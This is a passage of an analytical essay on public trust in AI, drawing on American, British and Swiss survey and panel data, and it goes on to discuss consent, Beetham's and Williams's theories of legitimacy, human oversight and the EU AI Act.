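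A welfare office that scores claims for fraud would be a good place to test whether approval depends on what people know. Researchers could tell one group of residents what share of the people flagged by the score are innocent, and tell a second group the same figure along with the error rate of human officials. A third group would get neither figure. The second group matters because even if one in three flagged claimants is innocent, that counts against the score only if officials do better. The researchers should also ask beforehand what people think the score's error rate is. Residents who already knew it, and approved because it was low, would have no reason to change their minds.

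The British press is free to publish such a figure, so residents have a better chance of hearing it than the Chinese students had of hearing about repression. But only 18% of adults know that AI plays any part in welfare assessments. Most of the rest would probably first learn the error rate from the researchers, and any approval they had expressed before then would have been uninformed.

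## AI assistants: rising use and falling trust

Few people know whether a computer has ever scored them, but people usually know when they are using a chatbot. Their opinions of AI assistants therefore rest on more experience, and in the United States chatbot use is growing quickly. In June 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 49% in February and 33% in August 2024. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one. Someone who tried one once and gave up could have said yes to that question but no to the newer one, so the real rise is probably at least as large as these figures suggest.

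Over the same period, Americans' attitudes toward AI have either worsened or stayed poor, depending on the question. But few pollsters ask about trust in a particular assistant. Most ask about worry, harm, or trust in the businesses and governments behind AI, and the answers don't always follow the same trend.

### Worry, harm and trust in American polls

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. In the latest wave, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

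| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |

Concern rose 15 points in five years, but 14 of them came in the eight months between December 2022 and August 2023. Changes since then are small enough to be chance. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question opened with a short explanation of what AI programs do, which Pew later dropped. Concern moved only one point when the wording changed, so the wording does not explain the jump. ChatGPT came out less than three weeks before the December 2022 survey, and most people probably formed their first opinion of it during those eight months.

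The flat total since 2023 hides two opposite movements, which McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, made visible by dividing the answers by age:

| More concerned than excited | 2026 | 2023 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 55% | 42% | 31% |
| Ages 30–49 | 51% | 48% | 34% |
| Ages 50–64 | 47% | 59% | 41% |
| Ages 65 and over | 59% | 61% | 43% |

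Concern rose among the young, as McClain and Park stress, but it fell by almost as much among people aged 50 to 64. The members of each age group also change. Someone who was 27 in 2021 had left the youngest group by 2026, so part of the rise may come from new adults who were already wary of AI. Pew draws its respondents from a standing pool, so some people have probably answered in several years, but the published series gives only totals, not individuals' answers over time.

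Young adults are increasingly concerned about AI, but many still use it. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a yearly survey with Bentley University, finds that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then slipped to 27%, which is still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest among adults under 30. In one year, the share of them with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

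Pew shows almost no improvement before 2026, probably because its questions differ from Gallup's. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026, fewer than before. Someone can move from that answer to "more harm" without becoming more concerned. Pew found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026, but it has no figure for 2025. If confidence rose and fell in between, as Gallup's measure did, Pew would have missed it.

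Some of the distrust concerns politics more than AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president during that time probably explains most of this reversal.

Attitudes to AI in medicine have also become less favourable. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults that SSRS (2026) ran for Ohio State University's medical centre, 42% were open to AI being part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%.

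One pollster reports the opposite trend. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to about four in ten, and that 42% of voters expect AI to be more helpful while 39% expect it to be more harmful. The post gives no starting figure for worry, so the size of the fall is unclear. Age may explain some of the difference in trends, since voters tend to be older than the adult population and Pew also found concern easing among people in their fifties and early sixties.

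### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The polls above are mostly about AI in general. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of the Swiss public about particular decisions. The first covered 1,514 people in January and February 2022, and the second covered a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. The researchers weighted both samples to match the population by age, gender, language region, education and politics.

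Participants first read a definition of AI, with examples such as Amazon's Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and were told to ignore science-fiction robots. Then they considered seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide, and how humans and AI should divide the work. The table gives averages over all seven decisions and omits "I don't know" answers.

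| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| *If AI decided, this would be:* | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| *The best arrangement would be:* | | |
| Only a human decides | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
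| AI decides and a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Outright rejection rose by about six points, but the combined share of people giving either negative answer rose by only five, from 47% to 52%. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together in some way, though that majority shrank from 72% to 67%. The drop in average acceptance was statistically significant for at least four of the seven decisions. Women became less accepting in five of them, and men only for loans. The views of people with university degrees barely changed, while people with less education became more critical.

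Baumann and colleagues associate the shift with the boom in generative AI but do not claim that the boom caused it. ChatGPT reached everyone in Switzerland at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Other events could also have contributed, such as the March 2023 collapse of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, which might have made people warier of how banks grant loans. A purely Swiss cause is unlikely, however, because concern in the United States jumped at about the same time.

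If ChatGPT was responsible, its effect was indirect, since none of the seven decisions involves a chatbot and the definition of AI did not mention one. By the summer of 2023, 96% of participants had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Some may have caught it making mistakes and concluded that software should not decide who leaves prison. Others may only have read more news about AI, which took up a growing share of Swiss coverage. The answers from 2022 may also have been first impressions of uses that people had rarely considered, like British adults' views on welfare scoring, in which case some of the lost acceptance was never well informed.

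### Whether learning about AI changes trust

In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. If knowledge built trust, attitudes should have improved over those two years, though a poll cannot show whether learning about AI changes attitudes, because people who read about AI differ in other ways from people who don't.

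Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran an experiment with 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel in March and April 2024. Each participant read three short passages, about language, medicine and dating. One randomly assigned group read about advances in AI, namely GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other group read about scientific advances in the same fields that did not involve AI.

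People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine, where an error could do the most damage, and largest in dating. Women distrusted the AI advances more than men did, and older people more than younger ones. Fear mattered most in explaining the gap for language, excitement for medicine, and the expected benefit to society for dating.

Because both groups read something, the experiment shows that news about AI inspires less trust than other science news, but not that it lowers the trust people had before. The passages also differed in more than the presence of AI. For example, someone might dislike the idea of a romance with a chatbot however well the software works. Still, the medical result suggests that people judge AI by its purpose, and that high stakes do not always make them more suspicious of it.

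### Following the same people

Panels that survey the same people repeatedly are rarer, and most have reported only part of what they measured. The largest, described in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. Like that of the German privacy panel, its analysis separates a person's usual level of trust from changes over time. People with consistently higher trust in political institutions, especially the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI.

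Koivula and colleagues see political trust as a shortcut for judging technology. As with trust in the police and their cameras, the shortcut is sound only if people would find out when the EU failed to enforce its rules. Steady differences between people also cannot explain a sudden change in public mood like the one in 2023.

*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes a panel study, run from Tübingen in Germany, that surveyed American users six times at two-month intervals from September 2024 to July 2025. Participants answered questions about their favourite assistant, including how useful, credible and creepy they found it.

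In Luther and Sarigül's *From Tools to Companions*, participants increasingly called their assistant a tool, although the researchers had expected them to come to see it as a social being. Their intention to use AI started high and declined, with a slight recovery. WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI* reports similar results from a six-wave American study that matches the Tübingen panel in size and length. Participants became less willing to hand tasks to AI or tell it things about themselves. The decline was clear in personal matters, but their willingness to use AI for professional writing held fairly steady.

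In *Tool or Social Actor*, Klein and Utz analysed four waves of data and found that people who saw their assistant as a social being also tended to find it more enjoyable and intelligent, and therefore more credible. This pattern appeared when they compared different people within each wave, but not when they followed changes in the same person over time. The study therefore offers no evidence that an assistant gains credibility with a user by coming to seem more social and enjoyable.

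The people who stayed in the panel are not typical Americans. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and accepted only those who used AI or were open to using it. The participants therefore began with unusually favourable views, which left more room to fall than to rise. However, the opening questions of the final survey, Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, end the interview for anyone who neither uses AI nor expects to. A participant who had turned against AI completely would drop out of the results, which would make the decline look smaller. According to Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, 1,007 people answered the first wave and 434 the last.

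A much smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI use is rising while users' judgement is doubtful. It surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% (11 of 21 people) to 96% (22 of 23), but the samples were small. The groups also changed between waves, with 36 people in the second, so newcomers could account for part of the increase.

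The participants used AI most for difficult problems and became less confident that they could verify those answers. On the most complex problem, 48% of answers were correct, but participants' confidence in the answers was about 35 percentage points higher. The sample is too small to show much about other people, but the finding is consistent with the earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable assistants.

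Repeated contact can also raise people's opinion of an assistant. In the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who returned to a chatbot for several sessions rated it as more competent and useful each time and felt closer to it. They also disclosed more about themselves, the opposite of what happened in the six-wave study. The setting may explain the difference, since participants in the experiment used a chatbot the researchers provided, while those in the six-wave study answered questions about an assistant they used in daily life.

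### Why use can rise while trust falls

Use can rise while trust falls partly because people can distrust the companies that make AI, or fear its effect on society, and still find their own assistant useful. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to harm them personally. Three in ten adults said that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said that they hurt it. Since about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users believe that the tools make them more productive.

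Even so, few chatbot users are enthusiastic about AI. In June 2026, 51% of adults used chatbots, while 9% of adults were more excited than concerned about AI. Therefore at least 42% of adults, or more than four in five users, used chatbots without being more excited than concerned.

**New users.** People who start using assistants later may trust them less than early users do. Suppose 33 of 100 adults used an assistant in 2024 and 20 of them trusted it. By 2026 another 18 have joined, of whom 5 trust it. Trust among users has fallen from 61% to 49%, although nobody has changed their mind. This can explain a decline in a survey of users, but not in the Pew and Gallup polls, which sample all adults and so already covered the newcomers before they started using assistants.

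*Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) combined two rounds of a British government survey, from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in all. It found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly. The gap was especially wide among people worried about the technology's effects on mental health or the environment, so worry seems to have kept more women than men away. Stephany and Duszynski argue that this reluctance can be a reasonable response to harms nobody has fixed. But in a country where half the population uses chatbots, the new users can't all be optimistic about AI.

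Employers can raise AI use by requiring it, without raising trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots at work, and in the Rutgers survey from July 2026, 31% of workers said their job requires AI. About six in ten American adults have a job, so that 31% is roughly 19% of all adults. Even if all of them used chatbots reluctantly, they would make up less than half of the 42% of adults who use chatbots without being mainly excited.

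British workers seem to have more freedom to refuse AI. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* (2026), which surveyed 2,900 full-time employees, 63% said they sometimes choose not to use AI tools available to them. Sixty percent had no AI guidelines at work or didn't know whether they had any. Fifty-eight percent were optimistic about AI at work, up from 56% a year earlier, but the difference could be chance. In both years, 61% felt overwhelmed by the pace of change. Workers can feel pressure from that pace as well as from a manager's order, but these figures don't show whether people who must use AI trust it less than colleagues who chose it.

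Many people meet AI in products they already had. In February 2026, 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 49% used chatbots. At least 11% therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot, and many of them probably never decided to start using AI. The same survey found that 35% own a smart speaker. Patients may be even less aware of their exposure, since 46% of adults don't know whether a healthcare provider has ever used AI in their care.

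Contact with AI can spread without trust because AI is built into other products. This explains less of the rise in chatbot use, since most people have to open a chatbot and type a question. The distinction is less clear for Copilot and Meta AI, which 17% and 14% of adults use, because both also appear inside office programs or social apps.

People may rely on an assistant more as they learn where it fails, because they know when to check it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) studied students learning to program with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. After a first lesson, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. After extended use, losses of trust were more common, but students were also more likely to say that its output matched that of a highly competent person. They could think highly of the tool and still be wary of it,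 as well-calibrated trust requires if both opinions are accurate.

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it, an advantage most users lack. Participants in Hümmer and colleagues' study used AI most where they found its answers hard to prove. The May 2026 poll described earlier also found that many Americans act on AI answers without checking them. Careful use is probably common among people who can test the results, but it probably doesn't account for most of the growth in AI use.

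### How much of it is resignation

The closest thing to a national measure of resignation about AI is a pair of Pew questions, one about how much control people have and the other about whether they want more. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports answers to similar questions about medical care from 3,488 adults surveyed a year later. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

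| | AI in one's health care, June 2026 | AI in one's life, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have little or no control or say | 53% | 57% |
| Want more | 63% | 61% |
| Comfortable with what they have | 21% | 17% |
| Not sure whether they want more | 16% | 21% |
| Both little control and wanting more, if unrelated | 33% | 35% |
| Smallest and largest possible overlap | 16–53% | 18–57% |

These questions cover both halves of the definition of resignation, and in one respect they do so better than the Annenberg researchers' two statements. They don't ask people to agree with a statement, which some people tend to do whatever it says, and they let people answer that they are content or undecided. But Pew published the two answers separately, so the share of adults who gave both could be anywhere from about a sixth to more than half. Pew could find the exact share by cross-tabulating the answers it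 already has.

A joint figure would still overstate resignation by counting people who have little control but think they could get more, such as a worker who fights a compulsory AI tool through the union. The 2025 questions also cover different kinds of control, the first over whether AI is used and the second over how. Pew could use them to measure resignation by also asking, "If you tried, could you get more control?"

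The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, mostly because fewer people were unsure. As in the Annenberg surveys, the trend gives no sign that people are getting used to a lack of control by no longer wanting it.

People who keep using an AI assistant after it makes serious mistakes may seem resigned when they are not. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports an ethnographic study of people who had made conversational AI part of their daily lives. Many saw consequential errors but explicitly said these were no reason to cut back. They felt that the assistant let them do much more, and this mattered more to them than its failures. Their loyalty is not resignation, because they welcome the control they think the assistant gives them, but it is not warranted trust either if no mistake would change it. Because the study covered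 only people who had already taken to AI, it cannot show how common this attitude is among reluctant users.

Other users did sound resigned at first, such as the people described earlier who started using AI because they thought it was inevitable. But 49% of American adults still don't use chatbots, so many people can refuse them, at least outside work. Resignation is more likely where people encounter AI through a search engine, a clinic or an employer's software.

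The six-wave American study comes closest to separating resigned users from careful ones. People who resent AI but feel stuck with it can be expected to stop using it only where they have a choice. Participants became less willing to use AI for personal matters, while their willingness to use it for professional writing held up. Careful users would show the same pattern if they found that AI drafts reports well but gives poor advice about a marriage. Telling the two groups apart would require knowing which participants could have stopped using AI at work.

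## Whether public acceptance can make AI and its oversight legitimate

Whether someone could have stopped using an AI system matters for more than how researchers classify her. A company or government may point to the millions of people who carry on and conclude that it has their permission. Legitimacy means rightful authority, as distinct from power that people merely put up with, and the argument that acceptance confers it runs as follows:

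1. People go on using AI systems, or living with them.
2. Someone who goes on when she could stop consents to the system.
3. Consent makes the system, and the way its owners run it, legitimate.

Acceptance is sometimes a good argument for legitimacy. Suppose a hobbyist tries three chatbots, reads what each company does with her questions and pays for the one she likes best. She understands the service and could cancel it at any time. It would be odd to call the company's dealings with her illegitimate just because somebody else dislikes the terms.

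But she agreed only for herself when she subscribed. She cannot give a company permission to score her neighbour's loan application, or to expose him to the catastrophic risks that METR's reviewers considered. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, and any catastrophe would affect them too.

The argument is weaker still for scoring and surveillance, where the people affected are not the users. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that people often have to use public services and pay for them through taxes, whether or not they want AI involved. A welfare claimant goes on dealing with a scoring system only because she needs the money.

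### Whether carrying on expresses consent

American privacy law relies heavily on consent. In most cases a company may take and even sell people's data as long as its privacy policy discloses the practice and people do not opt out. European law requires explicit agreement when consent is the legal basis. In both systems, a person's agreement is supposed to make the company's practice permissible.

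Turow and colleagues argue that most Americans cannot give this agreement. They adapt Robert Levine's definition of consent for medical research, which requires that a person know enough about the risks and benefits to decide, and choose freely, "without undue inducement" or coercion. They reduce this to understanding and autonomy. A person must understand what companies do with her data and what the law allows, and must believe that companies will leave her free to refuse.

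The 2022 survey measured understanding with the 17-question quiz and autonomy with the two-statement test for resignation. It found that 57% of adults both failed the quiz and were resigned, 20% only failed the quiz, and 17% were only resigned. By these measures, 94% lacked at least one of the two things consent requires.

The fertility apps that many women use to plan a pregnancy show why understanding matters. In the survey, 82% of adults did not know that the main American health privacy law does not stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers. In 2022, after the Supreme Court let states regulate abortion, privacy experts urged women to delete the apps because records of attempts to conceive might harm them. A woman who had agreed to an app's terms a year earlier could not have weighed that risk, because it did not yet exist.

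The 94% is still a poor estimate of how many people cannot consent to a particular deal. The quiz covered the law on what social media platforms publish and the rules for websites that compare air fares, and a shopper doesn't need to know either before accepting a loyalty card. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing much medicine, as long as the surgeon explains the operation. The finding that 60% of adults agreed they did not understand how digital marketers learn about them bears more directly on consent.

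Resignation is also an imperfect measure of whether someone is free to refuse. The two statements are about marketers in general, and a person can feel helpless about them but still turn one down. The 2022 figures imply that about half of resigned people would not have taken the supermarket's discount. Conversely, a woman may believe she is free to refuse, then learn that the store has bought her data elsewhere. Consent seems to need both the belief that one can refuse and the ability to do so.

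Medical research sets a high standard because the stakes are high, but everyday purchases such as bread don't need to meet Levine's definition. A sensible rule would require more understanding and more freedom as the possible harm grows. A few clear sentences and a cancel button might be enough for a chatbot that helps with crosswords, but an assistant that stores years of conversations about someone's health should require much more.

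Some researchers and companies hope to repair consent by informing people better. Apple and Google have required app developers to fill in privacy labels modelled on food nutrition labels. In January 2021, a Washington Post journalist checked some of Apple's labels and found inaccurate ones. A false label is worse for consent than no label, because a user who relies on it wrongly believes she understands what she is agreeing to.

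### Conduct, surveys and paternalism

Marketers answer that people's behavior is better evidence of their preferences than surveys are. Anyone can tell an interviewer that she cares about privacy, but she has to give something up to act on it. Economists call the preferences that people show in their choices "revealed preferences". The marketers have a point, since people do disclose more than they say they will, as they did in one experiment described earlier.

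But a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person thinks she has. If a town has only one landlord, a tenant who pays her rent every month shows that she would rather live in the flat than on the street, but not that she thinks the rent is fair or that she would stay if a second landlord arrived. Likewise, a woman who keeps using a service she believes is as bad as all the others shows only that she prefers it to having none.

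What people do is better evidence of what they accept when refusing is easy and they know it. Apple requires apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps, and a person can decline with one tap and keep using the app. If she agrees, that is reasonably good evidence that she does not mind being tracked, though it is weaker if she thinks the company will track her anyway. Behaviour shows only how people rank the options they see, but researchers can use surveys to ask about options nobody has offered them.

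Turow and colleagues conclude from their findings that consent, whether opt-in or opt-out, should no longer permit companies to collect data. They want lawmakers to ban both targeting ads with people's data and selling that data for marketing. Companies could still advertise cars on a website about cars.

Defenders of the present system could call this paternalism, meaning that the state would override people's choices for their own good. The same survey gives some support to the charge. Sixty-nine percent of adults trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data, 47% would have taken the supermarket's offer, and 39% thought it acceptable for a store to build a picture of them to serve them better. A complete ban would take away deals that some informed people want.

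Part of the charge fails, however, because most people asked for rules. Voters who want Congress to restrict companies are choosing a restriction themselves, as workers do when they vote for a maximum-hours law that each would find hard to negotiate alone. This does not answer the objection from the minority who would rather keep the deal. People who want regulation also may not want this particular ban, since the survey measured only how urgent they thought it was for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information.

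A less drastic rule would leave data collection off unless people turned it on, let them refuse without penalty, and ban only uses that nobody could reasonably foresee when agreeing. This would respect the informed shopper and stop companies from treating everyone else's inaction as permission. But it would depend heavily on honest design, because a company could still wear people down with repeated requests.

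### Legitimacy and the belief in it

If carrying on did express consent, or if surveys found that most people thought AI companies were entitled to their power, the sociologist Max Weber would have called that power legitimate, because he defined legitimacy as people's belief in it. The political theorist David Beetham thought this definition had done great damage. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he objects that it makes legitimacy a matter of good public relations. On that view, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their publicity had failed, rather than because anything was wrong with how they ruled.

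Beetham's alternative is that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they believe it is legitimate. Legitimacy can therefore decline while the public is quiet. His example is the British electoral system, which lost legitimacy as parties' shares of seats drifted further from their shares of votes. The public's belief in representation had not changed, and few people had yet complained.

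Beetham tests legitimacy by asking whether those in power acquired and use that power lawfully, whether the rules fit the society's established beliefs and values, and whether people have consented through actions that their society recognises as consent. The table applies these tests to American companies' collection of personal data online, using the 2022 survey.

| Beetham's test | Evidence on data collection in the United States | Result |
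|---|---|---|
| Is it lawful? | Mostly, if the privacy policy discloses it | Largely passes |
| Do the rules fit people's values? | 91% want control, and 88% reject secret collection in return for a discount | Largely fails |
| Do recognised actions show consent? | People click "accept", but most do not know what a privacy policy promises | Weak |

Beetham's third test gives some support to the argument from acceptance. He allows that people can consent from many motives, including self-interest, so a contract binds someone who signed it without enthusiasm, and resignation alone would not void it. His view conflicts with that of Turow and colleagues because he looks for a public act and they look for a state of mind.

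But those involved have to understand the public act as consent. Beetham's examples include swearing an oath, signing a contract and voting, which people understand as commitments. He rejects "tacit consent", the idea associated with the philosopher John Locke that people can consent without any such act. Continuing to use a service looks like tacit consent. Clicking "accept" is closer to signing a contract, but its meaning is doubtful when a third of adults think that a privacy policy promises not to share their data without permission.

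Beetham also thinks that researchers waste their time when they ask people whether power is legitimate, because the evidence is public and consists of laws, established values, and acts of consent. On his account, surveys can still be useful for showing what people value. Asking "Do you want control over your data?" helps with his second test, while asking "Do you think AI companies are legitimate?" mostly measures reputation.

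### Acceptance that power has produced

Beetham's second test has a weakness if the powerful can shape people's values to fit their own rules. If the drift that Turow and colleagues fear happens, decades of data collection might change people's values, and a survey in 2050 might then find that data collection suited everybody's values.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that a state must offer each person it rules a justification for its power that goes beyond its ability to force her to obey. Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, her acceptance of that justification does not count if the power in question produced the acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, gives the example of a state that indoctrinates children through compulsory schooling. If they grow up to endorse the state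 only because of that indoctrination, their endorsement does not help show that its power is justified.

A resigned person usually has not accepted a justification, so resignation that companies have cultivated usually differs from the case Williams had in mind, despite the resemblance. The shopper who thinks she cannot keep her purchases private accepts this as she would accept bad weather, without coming to believe that the supermarket is entitled to know about them. Her resignation therefore gives the supermarket no legitimacy, and this would be true even if hackers and government spies, rather than any company, had made her feel helpless. Who caused her resignation matters more for blame, and for how to cure it, than for legitimacy.

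Williams's principle matters more for people who have come to approve, such as a smartphone user who no longer wants privacy because he never had any, or a Chinese student who supports social credit and has read about it only in state media. The student is the clearer case, because the same state runs the scoring and controls the news about it. The principle applies to companies only by analogy, because Williams was writing about states, which, unlike a supermarket, can imprison people.

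Williams saw that the hard part is deciding what counts as having "produced" someone's acceptance. Aytac points to a stricter wording in Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*, which concerns someone who learns that another person's power is the "sole reason" she accepts a claim. Few attitudes to AI have a single cause. The car owners who trusted Tesla with their data had heard the company's message, but they had also driven the cars for years without noticing any harm. A test that disqualified acceptance because of any influence by the powerful would rule out even the support a government won by explaining itself to its citizens, while a test that required total control would let nearly all cultivated approval pass.

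Williams's point about learning the cause suggests a workable middle course. Researchers could tell people how their approval came about and see whether they still approve. The experiments that told Chinese students about repression did something close to this, and the students' support for social credit fell, though much of it remained. Offering smartphone users an easy way to refuse would test their approval similarly.

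Aytac thinks the principle can also disqualify too much. People may endorse a state that never coerced them because its power over others has become part of their identity. The state's power has then produced their acceptance, but nobody is dominating them. An AI example might be a resident who likes face-recognition cameras because they are aimed at people unlike her. Her support is suspect because of whom the cameras burden, not because anyone manipulated her.

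On Williams's view, the state owes a justification to every person it rules, including those who bear most of the risk, even if average approval is high. Black people in Britain are more likely than others to worry about police facial recognition, and other people's approval does not justify the cameras to a man who fears a false match. Williams grants that anyone with a grievance can demand a justification and that some demands are not genuine, so the state does not have to win him over. But it must give him a justification he could reasonably accept, such as evidence that the cameras rarely misidentify faces like his and a quick way to correct the errors they do make.

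Williams adds that people can fail to ask for a justification because those in power have trained them not to. A government must therefore give one even when nobody asks.

### Whether oversight should aim for trust

If acceptance cannot make an AI system legitimate, people may look to the bodies that check it. Those bodies also hold power, so Beetham's tests apply to them too. An evaluator invited by a company may be highly skilled, but no law or election gave it authority over the company. A regulator has that authority but may lack the skill, and public trust could hide either weakness.

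In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) value public trust because people adopt what they trust. In their mid-2025 survey of 3,727 British adults, the most common barrier to using generative AI was lack of trust in its content, named by 38%. More people saw AI as a risk to the economy (39%) than as an opportunity (20%). They warn that distrust delays useful technology, as it did with genetically modified crops.

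Gilbert and Zandermann want to build "justified trust" in AI through trials in real public services with published results, and they reject marketing as a substitute. In their view, a healthy public includes people who feel able to influence how AI develops, a feeling that resigned people lack. They also propose that a fair standard for a public system is whether it improves on the imperfect process it replaces.

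Even so, the paper's aim is faster adoption, which can conflict with honesty. In an example Laux and colleagues take from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Britain required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping to earn trust through openness, but the reports seem to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. A body that measured its success by trust would have a reason to stop publishing them, even if they made the public's trust more accurate.

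Gilbert and Zandermann also describe trust and use as a spiral in which each increases the other. Among people who used AI weekly, 26% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Both figures come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether trust or use comes first. If trust and use do increase each other, they would do so just as much for a bad system that people could not check.

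Another school of thought starts from distrust. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka noticed that, paradoxically, people can trust democratic institutions because those institutions assume that officials may be incompetent or dishonest. Voters can remove officials, courts can overrule them and a free press can expose them. Applied to AI, the idea is to design oversight that allows for an overseer's failure. Auditors would rotate, so that none grows dependent on one client. Agencies would have to show by experiment that the people supervising an AI system catch its mistakes, and would publish the results. Anyone harmed could appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

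These safeguards have drawbacks. An auditor who leaves after two years takes knowledge of the system with them, and a report full of failures may frighten people away from a service that is better than the old one. But the safeguards work whatever the public feels, so they protect people who trust the system and do not check it as well as people who are resigned to it and have stopped complaining.

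Human oversight is the clearest example of how a safeguard can increase trust in AI without protecting people. Most Swiss respondents wanted a human involved in AI decisions, and Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which more people trusted an AI-assisted care plan when told that a human remained in the process. They warn that telling people this may increase trust even if the human has little or no effect on the result. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and asks developers to help supervisors notice automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as supervisors' working conditions.

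### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has openly linked trust to adoption from the start. In a 2020 paper, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI, and the Act that followed aims both to promote AI and to control its risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks and allowed other high-risk systems onto the market if their remaining risks were acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that this confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

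The objection is partly about who decides what is acceptable. That depends on values as well as engineering, and the proposal left much of the judgement to developers, who have an interest in selling the system. For many high-risk systems, developers could check the systems themselves or hire an outside auditor. The proposal gave roles to providers, distributors and authorities but none to the people the systems are used to assess. A welfare claimant might find a one-in-fifty chance of wrongly losing her income unacceptable, while the developer might consider it excellent.

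They also argue that an institution earns trust over time by monitoring the system, explaining it and answering for its mistakes. They object to treating trustworthiness as something a product has on the day it goes on sale. A chatbot's certificate is weak evidence that it is trustworthy once the company has changed the model.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* reads the law more favourably. Ordinary people cannot test AI systems, so the Act requires developers to manage risks, high-risk systems to carry the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and regulators to supervise the certification. Because people rely on the mark instead of their own tests, their trust is warranted only if a bad system would be refused the mark or lose it.

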